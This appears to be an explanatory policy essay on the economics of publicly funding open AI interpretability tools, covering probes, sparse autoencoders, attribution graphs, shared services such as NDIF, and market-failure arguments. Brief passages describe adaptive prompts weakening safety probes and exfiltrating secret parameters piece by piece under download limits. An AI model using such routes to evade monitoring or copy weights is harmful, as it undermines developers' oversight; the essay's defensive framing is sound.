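# Public funding for open interpretability tools: the economic case, the ways to pay, and who benefits

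## What interpretability tools are, who makes them, and what a public good is

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers build tools for examining a model while it runs. Some are open, which means that anyone may use, inspect and modify the code and any trained parts it needs. Open tools come from AI companies, university laboratories, nonprofits and start-ups, most of which give them away. Giving a tool away earns its maker nothing directly, and some people want governments to pay for more of this work. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) recommends in *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025) that US federal agencies such as the National Science Foundation fund academic, nonprofit and government research, arguing that public investment keeps progress going "beyond commercial timelines".

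### Parameters and activations

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is a very long calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The calculation involves two kinds of numbers, called parameters and activations. Parameters are set during training, when the developer runs the model over trillions of words and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts them to improve the predictions. After training, they stay the same for every user and every question. Activations are the numbers the model computes while turning a particular input into an output, so they vary with the input. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates them.

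A training process sets a model's parameters automatically. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers only have to design this process, and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Anyone with a copy of a model can print every number in it, but several thousand decimals per token mean nothing to a person. An interpretability tool converts those numbers into something a person can use.

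### A probe, a sparse autoencoder and an attribution graph

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on another model's activations to detect one thing. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built one to detect the invented names, dates and citations that language models sometimes include in otherwise sound answers. Its input is a single token's activations from a layer about 95 per cent of the way through the model. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and uses a sigmoid function to convert the total into a probability between 0 and 1 that the token belongs to an invented item. In the simplest version, training sets only the weights and the constant.

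Getting examples to train on was the expensive part. Obeso and colleagues had a second AI model, with web search, check the names, dates and citations in long answers and mark the ones it could not support. A human checker agreed with 84 per cent of a sample of 50 labels. Despite the imperfect labels, the simple probe scored 0.87 on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation of real items from invented ones. A method that takes more computation, sampling several answers and measuring how much their meanings differ, scored 0.71.

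Running a probe takes very little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes roughly matched large language models doing the same screening, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has put such probes into the public versions of Gemini. The probes remain weak against attackers who keep adapting their prompts.

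Researchers who train a probe have to decide in advance what to look for, but with a sparse autoencoder they don't. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a short list of recurring patterns, which researchers call features. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released a large collection of these autoencoders with *Qwen-Scope* (2026). For Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters and 36 layers, each autoencoder takes in the 4,096 activations for one token at one layer. It scores them against a dictionary of some 64,000 features and keeps only the strongest 50 or 100, depending on the version. It outputs those features with a strength for each, from which it can approximately rebuild the original activations. Because only a limited number of features can be active at once, each tends to respond to a narrow range of text.

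Features have no labels at first, so researchers label each one by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and identifying what they have in common, often by asking another language model. The Qwen team used features to trace a fault in which a model answering an English prompt switched to Chinese partway through. The team ranked the features active during the faulty answer, found a strong one for Chinese text, and suppressed it while the model ran, which removed the stray Chinese. Labels can be misleading, though. ARI describes a feature that researchers had labeled as representing words beginning with S, but that very often did not activate on the word "short".

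An attribution graph traces the steps a model takes from a prompt to an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents several for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. One traces how the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *Circuit Tracing* describes the method in full. Researchers first train a more readable stand-in for part of the model, in this case with 30 million features. Software then calculates how strongly each active feature influenced the others on this prompt and drops the weak links. The output is a diagram in which points represent features and arrows represent influence. After the researchers grouped related features by hand, the arrows ran from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" together to Austin. The model also used some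 shortcut reasoning that skipped the Texas step.

The diagram describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Claude and switched on California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

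### Five layers of supply

Two months after the Dallas example appeared, Anthropic released a version of the method for outsiders to use, and several groups contributed to it. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the company's own researchers devised the method, and two participants in its fellowship programme wrote the code library. Decode Research built the interface on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate a graph in a browser. The trained stand-ins for Google's Gemma model came from a Google DeepMind project. The models studied were small open-weight models from Google and Meta, which means that the developers publish the parameters for anyone to download.

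A working interpretability tool has five layers: a published method, a code library, trained artefacts such as autoencoders, computing power, and access to a model. A researcher needs all five, and each has different suppliers.

Methods mostly reach the public as papers, which every kind of supplier writes. The byline of the review by Sharkey and colleagues includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT, Northeastern University, the nonprofit EleutherAI and the start-up Goodfire. Code also comes from a mix of suppliers. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes NNsight, a library from a group based mainly at Northeastern. It lets a researcher read or change a model's activations partway through a run with a few lines of Python. Organisations that compete for customers sometimes cooperate on papers and code. *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (Lin, 2025)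 announced an overview of circuit-tracing research, with open code, produced jointly by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode.

Trained artefacts cost far more to make, and the big releases have come from companies. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every size of the Gemma 3 family. To produce it, the company stored about 110 petabytes (110 million gigabytes) of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total, many times the size of the models under study. *Qwen-Scope* supplies 14 sets of autoencoders for seven models. The Qwen team trained them on in-house data, so outsiders can use and modify them but cannot repeat the training exactly. Goodfire has released autoencoders for two of Meta's Llama models.

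This part of the supply depends on what companies want to work on, which has been changing. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the Google DeepMind team behind the release has given lower priority to fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders. Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's team had spent the past year moving away from its long-term programme of breaking models down completely into understandable parts. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

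Computing power becomes the obstacle as models grow. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, before training an autoencoder on them. A first pass over a single layer used 3 billion tokens and filled about 33 terabytes of disk after compression. Ten machines with eight graphics processors each can do this in six hours, but Goodfire's engineers first had to rewrite part of the software that serves the model. A more naive approach would have taken nearly a week on the same hardware.

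Few university groups have eighty such processors. To address this, the Northeastern team built the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared machines and runs many researchers' experiments on the same copy. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also surveyed 184 interpretability papers to see which models researchers were studying. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent used models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25 per cent. Better open-weight models existed by then, so the team suspects that engineering and infrastructure partly held researchers back. The survey dates from 2024, and the models have grown considerably since.

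Outsiders have the least control over access to the model itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the parameters of their leading models secret, and the commercial interfaces to those models return text without the model's activations. An outside researcher could not have drawn the Dallas graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, however good the published method. The suppliers of open-weight models are also mostly companies. One exception is the nonprofit Ai2, which began a week of open releases on 30 November 2026 that covers model training as well as finished models.

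Nonprofits and start-ups also fund their work differently from the large companies. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that launched in October 2024, makes tools for describing what individual neurons in a model respond to and for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. In their opening letter, its founders argued that AI companies "cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety", because commercial priorities interfere, and that outside evaluators therefore need tools they can check for themselves. In an undated fundraising appeal, the laboratory gives a target of $11 million for the year and puts earned revenue at about 20 per cent of its funding. Goodfire, by contrast, is a business. It uses its main platform for its own research and with customers, and OpenAI has held talks about buying the firm or working with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research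 that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

### Rival, excludable, public

Economists sort goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as when someone eats a sandwich. It is excludable if its owner can stop people who don't pay from using it, as a cinema does by requiring tickets.

A public good is neither rival nor excludable. Street lighting is the usual example, since one pedestrian does not use up the light for the next, and nobody can switch it off only for people who didn't contribute. Whether a good is public in this sense does not depend on who supplies it. If a shopkeeper hangs a lamp over the pavement, the light is a public good. A council swimming pool with a turnstile is not one, even though the council pays for it, because the turnstile can keep people out.

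A club good is non-rival, but its owner can shut out people who don't pay. Subscription television is a club good because a new subscriber doesn't reduce what the others can watch, and the broadcaster scrambles the signal for non-subscribers.

A spillover is a benefit or harm of research that falls on people other than those who paid for it. If a baker develops a better loaf and a nearby shop copies it, that shop and its customers benefit from research they did not fund. Spillovers can also hurt people, as when a locksmith publishes a way to open a common lock and burglars use it.

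### Four questions about public money

The code of an open tool is like a street lamp in that one person's use takes nothing from anyone else, and its maker has given up the power to charge for it. The comparison does not hold for every layer, because the graphics processors needed to run a tool can serve only a limited number of users at once. The record so far does not show simply whether markets supply too few open tools when makers cannot charge. Companies have given away artefacts that were costly to produce, but they have decided for themselves which ones to make and when to stop.

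If there is a shortage, public money would cure it only by paying for research that would not have happened otherwise, which economists call additionality. A grant programme could instead bid up the salaries of a small pool of researchers, or fund tools that turn out to be of little use.

A large AI company can download a publicly funded tool as easily as a student can, and it has far more computing power and better models to use it on. Taxpayers might therefore subsidise firms that would have paid for the work themselves.

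The last question is whether openness damages the tools. A reader commenting on Transluce's opening letter warned that people will game any measure once they have access to it. The reader also saw an advantage in keeping an evaluation as a service, because whoever runs it can count how many times an AI company has attempted the test.

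## Whether interpretability tools are public goods or infrastructure

Whether an interpretability tool is a public good depends on the part in question. The five inputs to a working tool, from the published method to access to a model, differ in how rival they are and in how easily an owner can exclude people.

### Five inputs, several kinds of good

A published method comes closest to a pure public good. Any number of laboratories can draw attribution graphs without interfering with each other, and Anthropic could not take the idea back. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues use interpretability as an example of a public good in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They say intellectual property rights can restrict a new technique for a while, but the knowledge eventually spreads through the field, partly because AI safety researchers have usually shared preprints and code.

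Code costs almost nothing to copy, so whether it is a public good depends on whether its owner releases it. NNsight, the Northeastern group's library for reading and changing activations, is open to anyone. Anthropic's Garçon is used for similar work on large models, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe it as proprietary and internal. In economic terms, Garçon is a club good that only Anthropic can use. Trained artefacts such as sparse autoencoders also don't wear out with use, but their maker can withhold them.

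Computing power does run out, as a group at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany found when it built a European copy of NDIF, the shared service that runs researchers' experiments on large open-weight models. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group copied the software from GitHub, followed NDIF's guide and ran a pilot in May and June 2025. The software transferred well, and graphics processors were the main constraint. The group's three main models took up all eight of its processors: five for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, two for an 8-billion-parameter version and one for GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards. The software could not make spare memory on one processor available to another model. The group admitted 16 of the 29 researchers who applied, partly according to whether the machines could run what they proposed.

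Shared machines, though, are rival only when they are busy. The legal scholar Frischmann (2005), in *An Economic Theory of Infrastructure and Commons Management*, uses the term "partially (non)rival" for goods such as lakes, roads and computer networks, which have "finite, renewable, and sharable capacity". An extra driver on an empty motorway doesn't slow the others, but at rush hour every extra car does, and by midnight the road is empty again. Similarly, a half-second experiment on a shared cluster delays nobody on a quiet afternoon, but in the last week of the Ansbach pilot, when requests passed 700 in a day, it had to wait in a queue.

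A model's parameters are non-rival because they are just a large file, but a developer who keeps the file secret can exclude everyone else. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), some commercial interfaces return the probabilities of possible outputs as well as text, which permits a little interpretability research. Published parameters are enough to answer many interpretability questions, but finding out how training data produced a behaviour may also require the data, or snapshots of the model from partway through training.

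| Input | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can an owner keep people out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published method | No | No | Public good |
| Code library | No | Yes, until release | Public if open, club if not |
| Trained artefacts | No | Yes, until release | Public if open, club if not |
| Computing power | Yes, once the machines are busy | Yes | Club good when quiet, private good when full |
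| Access to a model's internals | No for the parameters, yes for the machines that run them | Yes, unless the developer publishes the parameters | Club good if closed, close to public if open-weight |

Blomquist and colleagues make a further distinction that limits what this table shows, between the good people ultimately want, which is safe AI, and the tools and resources that help provide it. Safe AI can be a public good even when the tools are not. If Google's secret probes stop somebody from getting help with a cyberattack, the would-be victims benefit even if they have never used Gemini. The case for openness therefore has to rest on other grounds, such as letting outsiders check the tools or build on them.

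The same paper is less clear about whether countries and companies would want to share such tools. It gives interpretability as an example of safety research that might also make AI more capable, but elsewhere lists interpretability tools among the work that can credibly be separated from capability. It also warns that calling safety a global public good could blur the responsibility of the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems.

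Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather drop the term "public good". In *We should talk less about public goods funding* (2025), he complains that people hear it as something a government makes. Whether a project qualifies then seems to depend on who is building it and what they say about their intentions. When he searched Twitter for "building a public good", he found commercial projects with their own digital tokens. Buterin prefers "open source", which has had an agreed definition for decades and covers most of the digital goods he has in mind.

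For code and trained artefacts this is good advice, because anyone can read a licence and see whether it is open. It works less well for the rest of the table. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) warn against treating "open source" and "public good" as the same thing. They argue that published parameters are "inert" for most people, who cannot afford the hardware to run them. They compare open models to a library where every book is free but the catalogue is so large that ordinary readers must hire a guide to find anything. The books are still a public good, but in practice only people who can pay for a guide can read them.

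### What would make them infrastructure

People who ask governments to fund interpretability often call it infrastructure, which suggests roads and power lines. The word can be little more than a compliment. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, for example, describe interpretability as infrastructure for private audits, certification and insurance, while admitting that the tooling and institutions for this do not yet exist at scale. Frischmann offers a stricter test. A resource is infrastructure if it meets three conditions:

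1. People can use it without leaving less for others, at least up to some capacity.
2. Most of the demand for it comes from people who need it to produce something else.
3. It serves as an input to a wide range of goods and services, including public goods and things nobody sells.

Roads, lakes and ideas all pass this test. Most of a road's value, for example, comes from the trade, work and visits it makes possible, and only a little from the pleasure of driving.

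Open methods and libraries easily meet the first condition, and a shared cluster meets it until users have to wait for a turn. They also meet the second, because people usually want a list of activations as a means to something else, such as catching invented citations, fixing a model that unexpectedly switches to Chinese, or publishing a finding.

Breadth is harder to establish. NNsight works with any network built in PyTorch, the most common programming framework for AI research, and NDIF includes an image generator as well as language models. *NDIF*, a conference abstract, offers the service to neuroscientists, who cannot record or alter a whole brain in fine detail but can do both to an artificial network. But the Ansbach group chose participants for their expertise in interpretability, so its pilot could not show whether anyone else would want the service. NDIF reports more than 100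 universities and laboratories and over 1,000 research citations. These figures show that researchers use it, but they don't measure how much of the resulting work matters outside interpretability. Frischmann expects this difficulty with all infrastructure, because the value of an input is hard to add up when its users produce knowledge or other things without a price.

His definition sets no minimum lifespan, but a government deciding what to fund would still care how long an input lasts, and the inputs differ in this too. A sparse autoencoder fits one layer of one model, so it loses most of its use when researchers move on to a newer model. The technique itself may also become outdated. Sengupta and colleagues report that autoencoders do not reliably find consistent features across training runs and model designs, and that other methods often do better on a benchmark for locating the parts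 of a model responsible for a behaviour.

The NNsight library and the NDIF service last longer because they can support new models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues first described them in July 2024, and NDIF now features gpt-oss-20B, which OpenAI released the following year. Researchers study it through the same interface. But the tools need continual maintenance. The Ansbach group had to rebuild parts of the system to run it on a university supercomputer with a different make of processor, and large models spread over several processors sometimes crashed. The libraries and shared services therefore pass Frischmann's test reasonably well as long as somebody maintains them, but most individual artefacts are too specialised to pass.

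Passing the infrastructure test does not by itself mean that access should be free and unlimited. Frischmann argues that infrastructure is a strong candidate for open access, but that someone must still decide whether to handle congestion by building more capacity, keeping some users out, or letting everybody wait. In a review of Frischmann's later book, *Infrastructure* (2012), the legal scholar Yochai Benkler names queuing as the most common substitute for price when everyone has equal access to a resource. The Ansbach group used both a queue and an admissions process. NDIF charges nothing, but NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the publicly funded machines to educational and research users who have a US affiliation or collaborator. The software has no such limit, so a researcher in Nairobi can run it if she has her own hardware.

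### How NDIF runs an outsider's code

NDIF is hard to classify because it combines open software, scarce computers and other people's models in one service. A grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) supports it, and its computing capacity comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois.

On her own computer, a researcher downloads a skeleton of the model, which gives its layers and their sizes without the parameters, and writes a few lines of Python against it. NNsight records those lines as a diagram of operations, called an intervention graph, without running them, and sends the graph to NDIF as a small text file. NDIF's server runs the model with the operations inserted at the right points and sends back only the values she marked for saving.

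Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give a formal version. They treat the model's calculation as a graph with a set of values, V, and a set of operations, A. The researcher's experiment is a second graph with its own values, V′, and operations, A′. Two kinds of connection join them:

- Getters, a subset of V × A′, carry a value out of the model and into an operation in the experiment.
- Setters, a subset of V′ × A, carry a value from the experiment back into an operation in the model.

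The experiment cannot use a value downstream of an operation to change that operation, because the calculation would depend on its own result. For instance, a researcher can use values from layer 10 to alter layer 20, but not the reverse in the same pass.

One example uses Llama-3.1-8B and the prompt "The truth is the". The intervention takes three lines of code and sets three neurons in layer 16 to the value 10 at the last token. The model then produces "lie" where it would have produced "truth".

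Researchers can also read and overwrite activations anywhere in the model, run training loops, and calculate gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if a given number in the model changed slightly. They work with a copy of the parameters, and their changes last only for their own experiment, so the next person gets the original model.

This lets many people share one loaded model. Garçon lets its users run arbitrary code, which could interfere with other people's work, so each user needs a separate copy. Loading one copy of a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of processor memory. NDIF loads each model once for everybody, so researchers don't have to wait for it to load. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, a standard intervention also ran faster through NDIF than on a dedicated machine for models of 3 billion parameters or more. Computing power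 is still rival, but good engineering can let more people use it before they get in each other's way.

NDIF features models ranging from GPT-J, a small language model from 2021, to Llama 3.1 405B, and NDIF's *Get Started* adds models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Outsiders can download the parameters of all these models, though the developers keep some control over who uses them. To send an experiment, a researcher must first get the model's skeleton from Hugging Face, a website that distributes models, where a developer can require people to ask permission. Most of what the developers keep private is how they trained the models.

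### Open inference

In the NDIF design, researchers send their code to the model's host, and the parameters stay there. In principle, a company could therefore let outsiders study a model without releasing its parameters. *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) proposed this to the US government in March 2025, as it was preparing its AI Action Plan. The paper compares three arrangements, in all of which the developer keeps the training process private.

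With closed models, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, outsiders see only the inputs and outputs, not the parameters or calculations. With open-parameter models, such as those of Meta and DeepSeek, outsiders can see both the parameters and the calculations, and anyone can copy the model. Under a third arrangement, open inference, outsiders can examine and alter the calculations as the model runs but cannot copy the parameters.

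Bau and colleagues argue that interpretability depends on this kind of access, and that American companies are holding the field back by refusing it. Their best evidence concerns reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released such models first, and Bau and colleagues considered them superior, but interpretability researchers were concentrating on DeepSeek-R1 because it was the one whose internals they could examine. The memo recommends sustained funding for NDIF and similar initiatives, a working group at the National Institute of Standards and Technology on technical standards, and dedicated computing power for interpretability research.

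The DeepSeek example shows that access affects what outsiders study. Tools for closed models are still valuable when the public has no access, because the companies that own the models always do. Anthropic traced the Dallas question through Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Google runs probes inside Gemini. Without outside access, though, nearly all of the tools' value goes to these companies.

The memo's larger claim is that whichever country masters interpretability will dominate AI. This claim rests mainly on two comparisons. Biochemistry gave drug companies an understanding of what they were making, and AOL, an internet provider that controlled access for millions of Americans, lost out to companies that made the open web useful. These comparisons are suggestive at best, and AOL was also selling dial-up connections just as broadband was replacing them. One supporting claim is also out of date. The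 memo described Meta as the only American company releasing large models openly, but OpenAI has since released open-weight models, including the one on NDIF's list.

The authors also have something to gain. David Bau directs NDIF, which they name in their first recommendation. Tom McGrath is chief scientist of Goodfire, which sells interpretability work, and Sarah Schwettmann is chief scientist of Transluce, which audits AI models under contract. Dylan Hadfield-Menell leads a research group at MIT on aligning AI with human goals. The authors disclose these roles in the memo, and the roles are no reason to doubt its description of how NDIF works, but they are a reason to want independent support for its forecast about national dominance.

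NDIF's experience with open models cannot show whether open inference would keep a model's parameters secret. A user who can compute with the parameters might try to save them a piece at a time. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposes to stop this with contracts and download limits. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes. If a service limited all its users together to 10 gigabytes of downloads a day, a thief would need the entire allowance for 200 days, which an attentive host would notice.

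Such a limit would restrict honest users too. Bau expects them to need only very small downloads, since they can do their calculations inside the service. But Heithoff and colleagues reported slow downloads of activation data as one of their main problems, which suggests that researchers want to download a lot of data. Goodfire's first pass over a single layer of Kimi K2 Thinking produced 33 terabytes, which would take about nine years to download under the same limit. Anyone training an autoencoder on that scale would have to use the host's machines, which would increase demand for the scarcest input.

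NDIF's present design is also difficult to use with closed models because the researcher's computer needs a skeleton of the model, which lists its layers and their sizes. Companies with closed models often treat these details as trade secrets.

### Why a closed-model developer would join

Bau's answer is mostly commercial. He argues that businesses building products on a closed model would invest more if they could see inside it and control it better, and that the developer would share in their success. Because a business may not want to show its data and best ideas to an AI company that could become a competitor, he also suggests that a neutral third party run the service, with the NSF-funded one as the first. But a neutral host would need a copy of the model's secret parameters on its own machines. A developer could avoid that by running NNsight on its own servers, as Fiotto-Kaufman and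 colleagues encourage companies to do, but its customers would then have to trust a possible competitor with their data and ideas.

The other main reason to join is safety testing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access for outside evaluators. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading outputs, grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access includes activations, gradients and the ability to train the model further. Both this paper and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) find that most outside evaluators get black-box access. Evaluators also get little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

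According to Charnock and colleagues, deeper access would help companies find dangerous abilities that prompting misses, and would make governments and the public more willing to believe the results. They weigh these benefits against the risk of leaks and the staff time that safeguards require. Even limited access can reveal information about a model. For example, researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design using only the output probabilities that its interface returned. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that people who can see inside a model may also find weaknesses to exploit.

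Charnock and colleagues think the benefits may outweigh the costs, and point out that companies often submit to outside assessments that no law requires. That is weak support for opening up the internals, because the assessments companies have volunteered for have mostly been black-box ones, which reveal little and are easy to arrange. They don't show whether a company would accept access that reveals more or is harder to arrange. Admitting a few evaluators under a confidentiality agreement would also create only a small club. For outsiders in general to have something to use their open tools on, companies would have to admit any researcher with an account.

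A company would also have practical costs. The standard software for serving models to many customers at once doesn't show the models' internals, so the company would have to run other software alongside it, on processors it could otherwise use to earn money.

Regulation could change the calculation, though current European rules require little. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively, so on their reading a company can meet the "best practice" standard without giving evaluators access to any of a model's activations.

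## The argument that markets supply too few open tools

AI companies build interpretability tools for their own use and give some of them away. The economic case for public money concerns the tools they leave out, which would help many people a little without helping any one company enough to cover the cost. The reasoning has three premises:

1. The maker of an open tool cannot charge most of the people who benefit from it.
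2. A firm pays for a tool only if it expects to earn or save more than the tool costs.
3. Some open tools would be worth more than their cost to everyone together, but less than their cost to each firm on its own.

If all three premises hold, firms acting alone will leave some worthwhile tools unbuilt. The premise that makers of open tools cannot charge for them is hard to dispute, since anyone may copy the code. The premise about how firms decide is a simplification, because some founders and researchers also care about safety for its own sake. Most of the disagreement is about how many tools are worth building for society as a whole but not for any single firm.

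### A $10 million tool

Suppose an open tool would cost $10 million to build. Five AI firms would each gain $3 million from it, and everyone else, from university researchers to the general public, would gain a combined $8 million. The tool would be worth $23 million, $13 million more than it costs. But a firm that built it alone would spend $10 million to gain $3 million, so none of them would do it.

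Let vᵢ be the tool's value to firm i, w its value to everyone else, and c its cost. The argument applies when the largest vᵢ is less than c, but the sum of all the vᵢ plus w is greater than c. Here, the largest vᵢ is 3 million, c is 10 million, and the total value is 23 million.

The five firms could split the cost at $2 million each, and each would gain $1 million. But any four could pay $2.5 million each and still gain, so each firm would prefer to let the others pay and get the tool for free. If two firms refuse to pay, the project collapses, because the tool is worth only $9 million to the other three, less than its $10 million cost. Five firms might still agree because there are so few of them, but the thousands of people who make up "everyone else" are much less likely to organise a collection.

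A market that fails to produce an open tool may still produce a closed one. One firm could build the tool, keep it closed and sell it to the other four at $2.5 million each. The sales would recover the full $10 million, and the firm's own use of the tool would be its profit. The tool would then be a club good, and if nobody outside the five firms could afford it, $8 million of possible benefit would be lost.

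Suppose instead that one of the five firms would gain $12 million from the tool rather than $3 million. It would build the tool for its own use and come out $2 million ahead, whatever the others did. The argument then fails, because a government that gave this firm $10 million would be paying for something the firm was going to do anyway. This is true even if the other firms and the public could gain another $20 million from the tool. Those gains might, however, justify paying the firm to release the tool if it would otherwise keep it to itself.

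Whether the argument works for a given tool depends on how much the firm that wants it most would gain from it, which outsiders rarely know.

### Nelson and Arrow

Long before modern AI, two economists associated with the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed this argument about scientific research in general.

Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) uses the logic of externalities, or spillovers, as Albuquerque (2008) explains in *Apresentação*, an introduction to a Brazilian reprint. Nelson pointed out that a firm may be right not to pursue an invention even when it sees strong demand, because the missing science would make the invention too expensive. For example, a hospital might pay well for a tool that reliably explained an AI system's diagnoses, but somebody would first have to work out how such a tool could function.

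The results of that earlier, basic research are hard to predict, and they often turn out to be useful to someone other than whoever paid. Nelson's example was Louis Pasteur, who accidentally gave some chickens a weak cholera culture. They recovered, and they stayed healthy when he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them. A company can profit from a surprise like this only if it is in the right business. Nelson therefore expected that the firms doing basic research would mainly be those with many different products, and that society would get too little of it by relying on firms alone. He thought universities were the best place for it, because they have reasons to publish quickly, and he suggested that firms share the cost of joint laboratories.

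Nelson also answered the objection that firms already do some basic research. A firm adds research until the last dollar only just pays for itself. If other people also benefit from that dollar, it is worth more than a dollar to society, and so is the next one, which the firm doesn't spend. On this reasoning, the existence of company laboratories is evidence that society should spend more. Nelson did not regard it as proof, because a dollar spent on research in a company may produce something quite different from a dollar spent on research in a university.

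Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons to expect firms to do too little research. Research is risky, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Firms can capture only part of the value of what they discover. Information costs the same to produce however many people use it, so any price high enough to reward the discoverer excludes people who could have used the discovery at almost no extra cost.

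To show how research benefits people who don't pay for it, Arrow imagined elaborate tests that reveal a metal's resistance to heat. Every manufacturer who uses the metal for that reason benefits, and so does an inventor who then studies chemically related metals. They couldn't all be charged under any workable patent law. Selling the information privately is also difficult, because buyers can't judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Arrow expected the shortage to be worst in basic research, because its results are mostly used in further research. Many interpretability methods are also used mostly in this way.

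Risk matters less for the biggest AI companies. Arrow noted that a large corporation with many projects, each small compared with its revenue, can act as its own insurer. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, a $10 million tool would cost less than 2 per cent of that revenue. Nelson's point about breadth also weakens the case, because a company that sells one general-purpose model to banks, hospitals and programmers can use a discovery about that model in all those markets.

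Arrow was less optimistic about dominant firms. He compared an inventor who licenses a cost-saving process to a competitive industry with a monopolist who invents the same process. If the saving is large enough, the inventor can collect all of the new monopoly profit, P′, in royalties. The monopolist already earns a profit of P, so it gains only the difference, P′ − P. A company that makes good money from models it doesn't understand may likewise see little to gain from understanding them. Arrow did grant, however, that a monopolist might capture more of an invention's value.

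Arrow concluded that the government, or some other body that doesn't have to make a profit, should finance research. Such a body could be a charity or foundation. He also saw no easy way to decide how much to spend, and thought the best anyone could do was estimate future returns from past ones.

In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson stood by most of his early work but had changed his mind on two points relevant here. He no longer thought universities could be explained only as a remedy for market failure, since they have their own purposes and habits. He had also concluded that much basic research starts from a practical puzzle. At Bell Laboratories, the physicist William Shockley's team built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and the attempt to explain it led to new theory and a Nobel Prize. Interpretability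 researchers similarly study models that work for reasons nobody fully understands. But Bell Laboratories belonged to a telephone company, so the example also shows that a private firm will sometimes pay for basic research to understand its own product.

A few writers reject even the general case. Terence Kealey argued in a 1996 book that research would do better without any government support. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, described his reading of history as wide but selective.

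### Watney's testimony to Congress

Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, an American innovation policy think tank, applied the argument to interpretability before a congressional committee in October 2023. In *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, Watney (2023) argued that the government should fund AI research even though companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, because the type of research funded matters more than the amount of money. He said that market failures lead companies to put less time into working out how models reach their decisions than into finding commercial uses for them. He proposed a programme on the scale of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to map human DNA, but admitted that the analogy was imperfect.

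Watney's evidence was that language models had become far more capable without matching progress in interpretability. That could mean that companies were spending too little on interpretability, but it could also mean that interpretability is harder than improving capabilities. Spending less on understanding a product than on selling it is not in itself a market failure. To show one, he needed some sign that more research would be worth its cost and that no company would do it. He gave no figure for companies' spending on interpretability, and the recent breakthrough he cited, on splitting a model's activations into readable features, came from a company, Anthropic.

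The genome comparison is also weak because a map of an AI model is likely to go out of date sooner. People share nearly all their DNA and it changes very slowly, so one map of the genome remains useful for decades. An AI developer will probably replace its model within a year or two. Funding methods for mapping models would therefore bring longer-lasting benefits than funding a map of one model.

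Still, Watney was right to distinguish the amount of research from its type, because a company could spend heavily on interpretability and neglect the parts outsiders need most.

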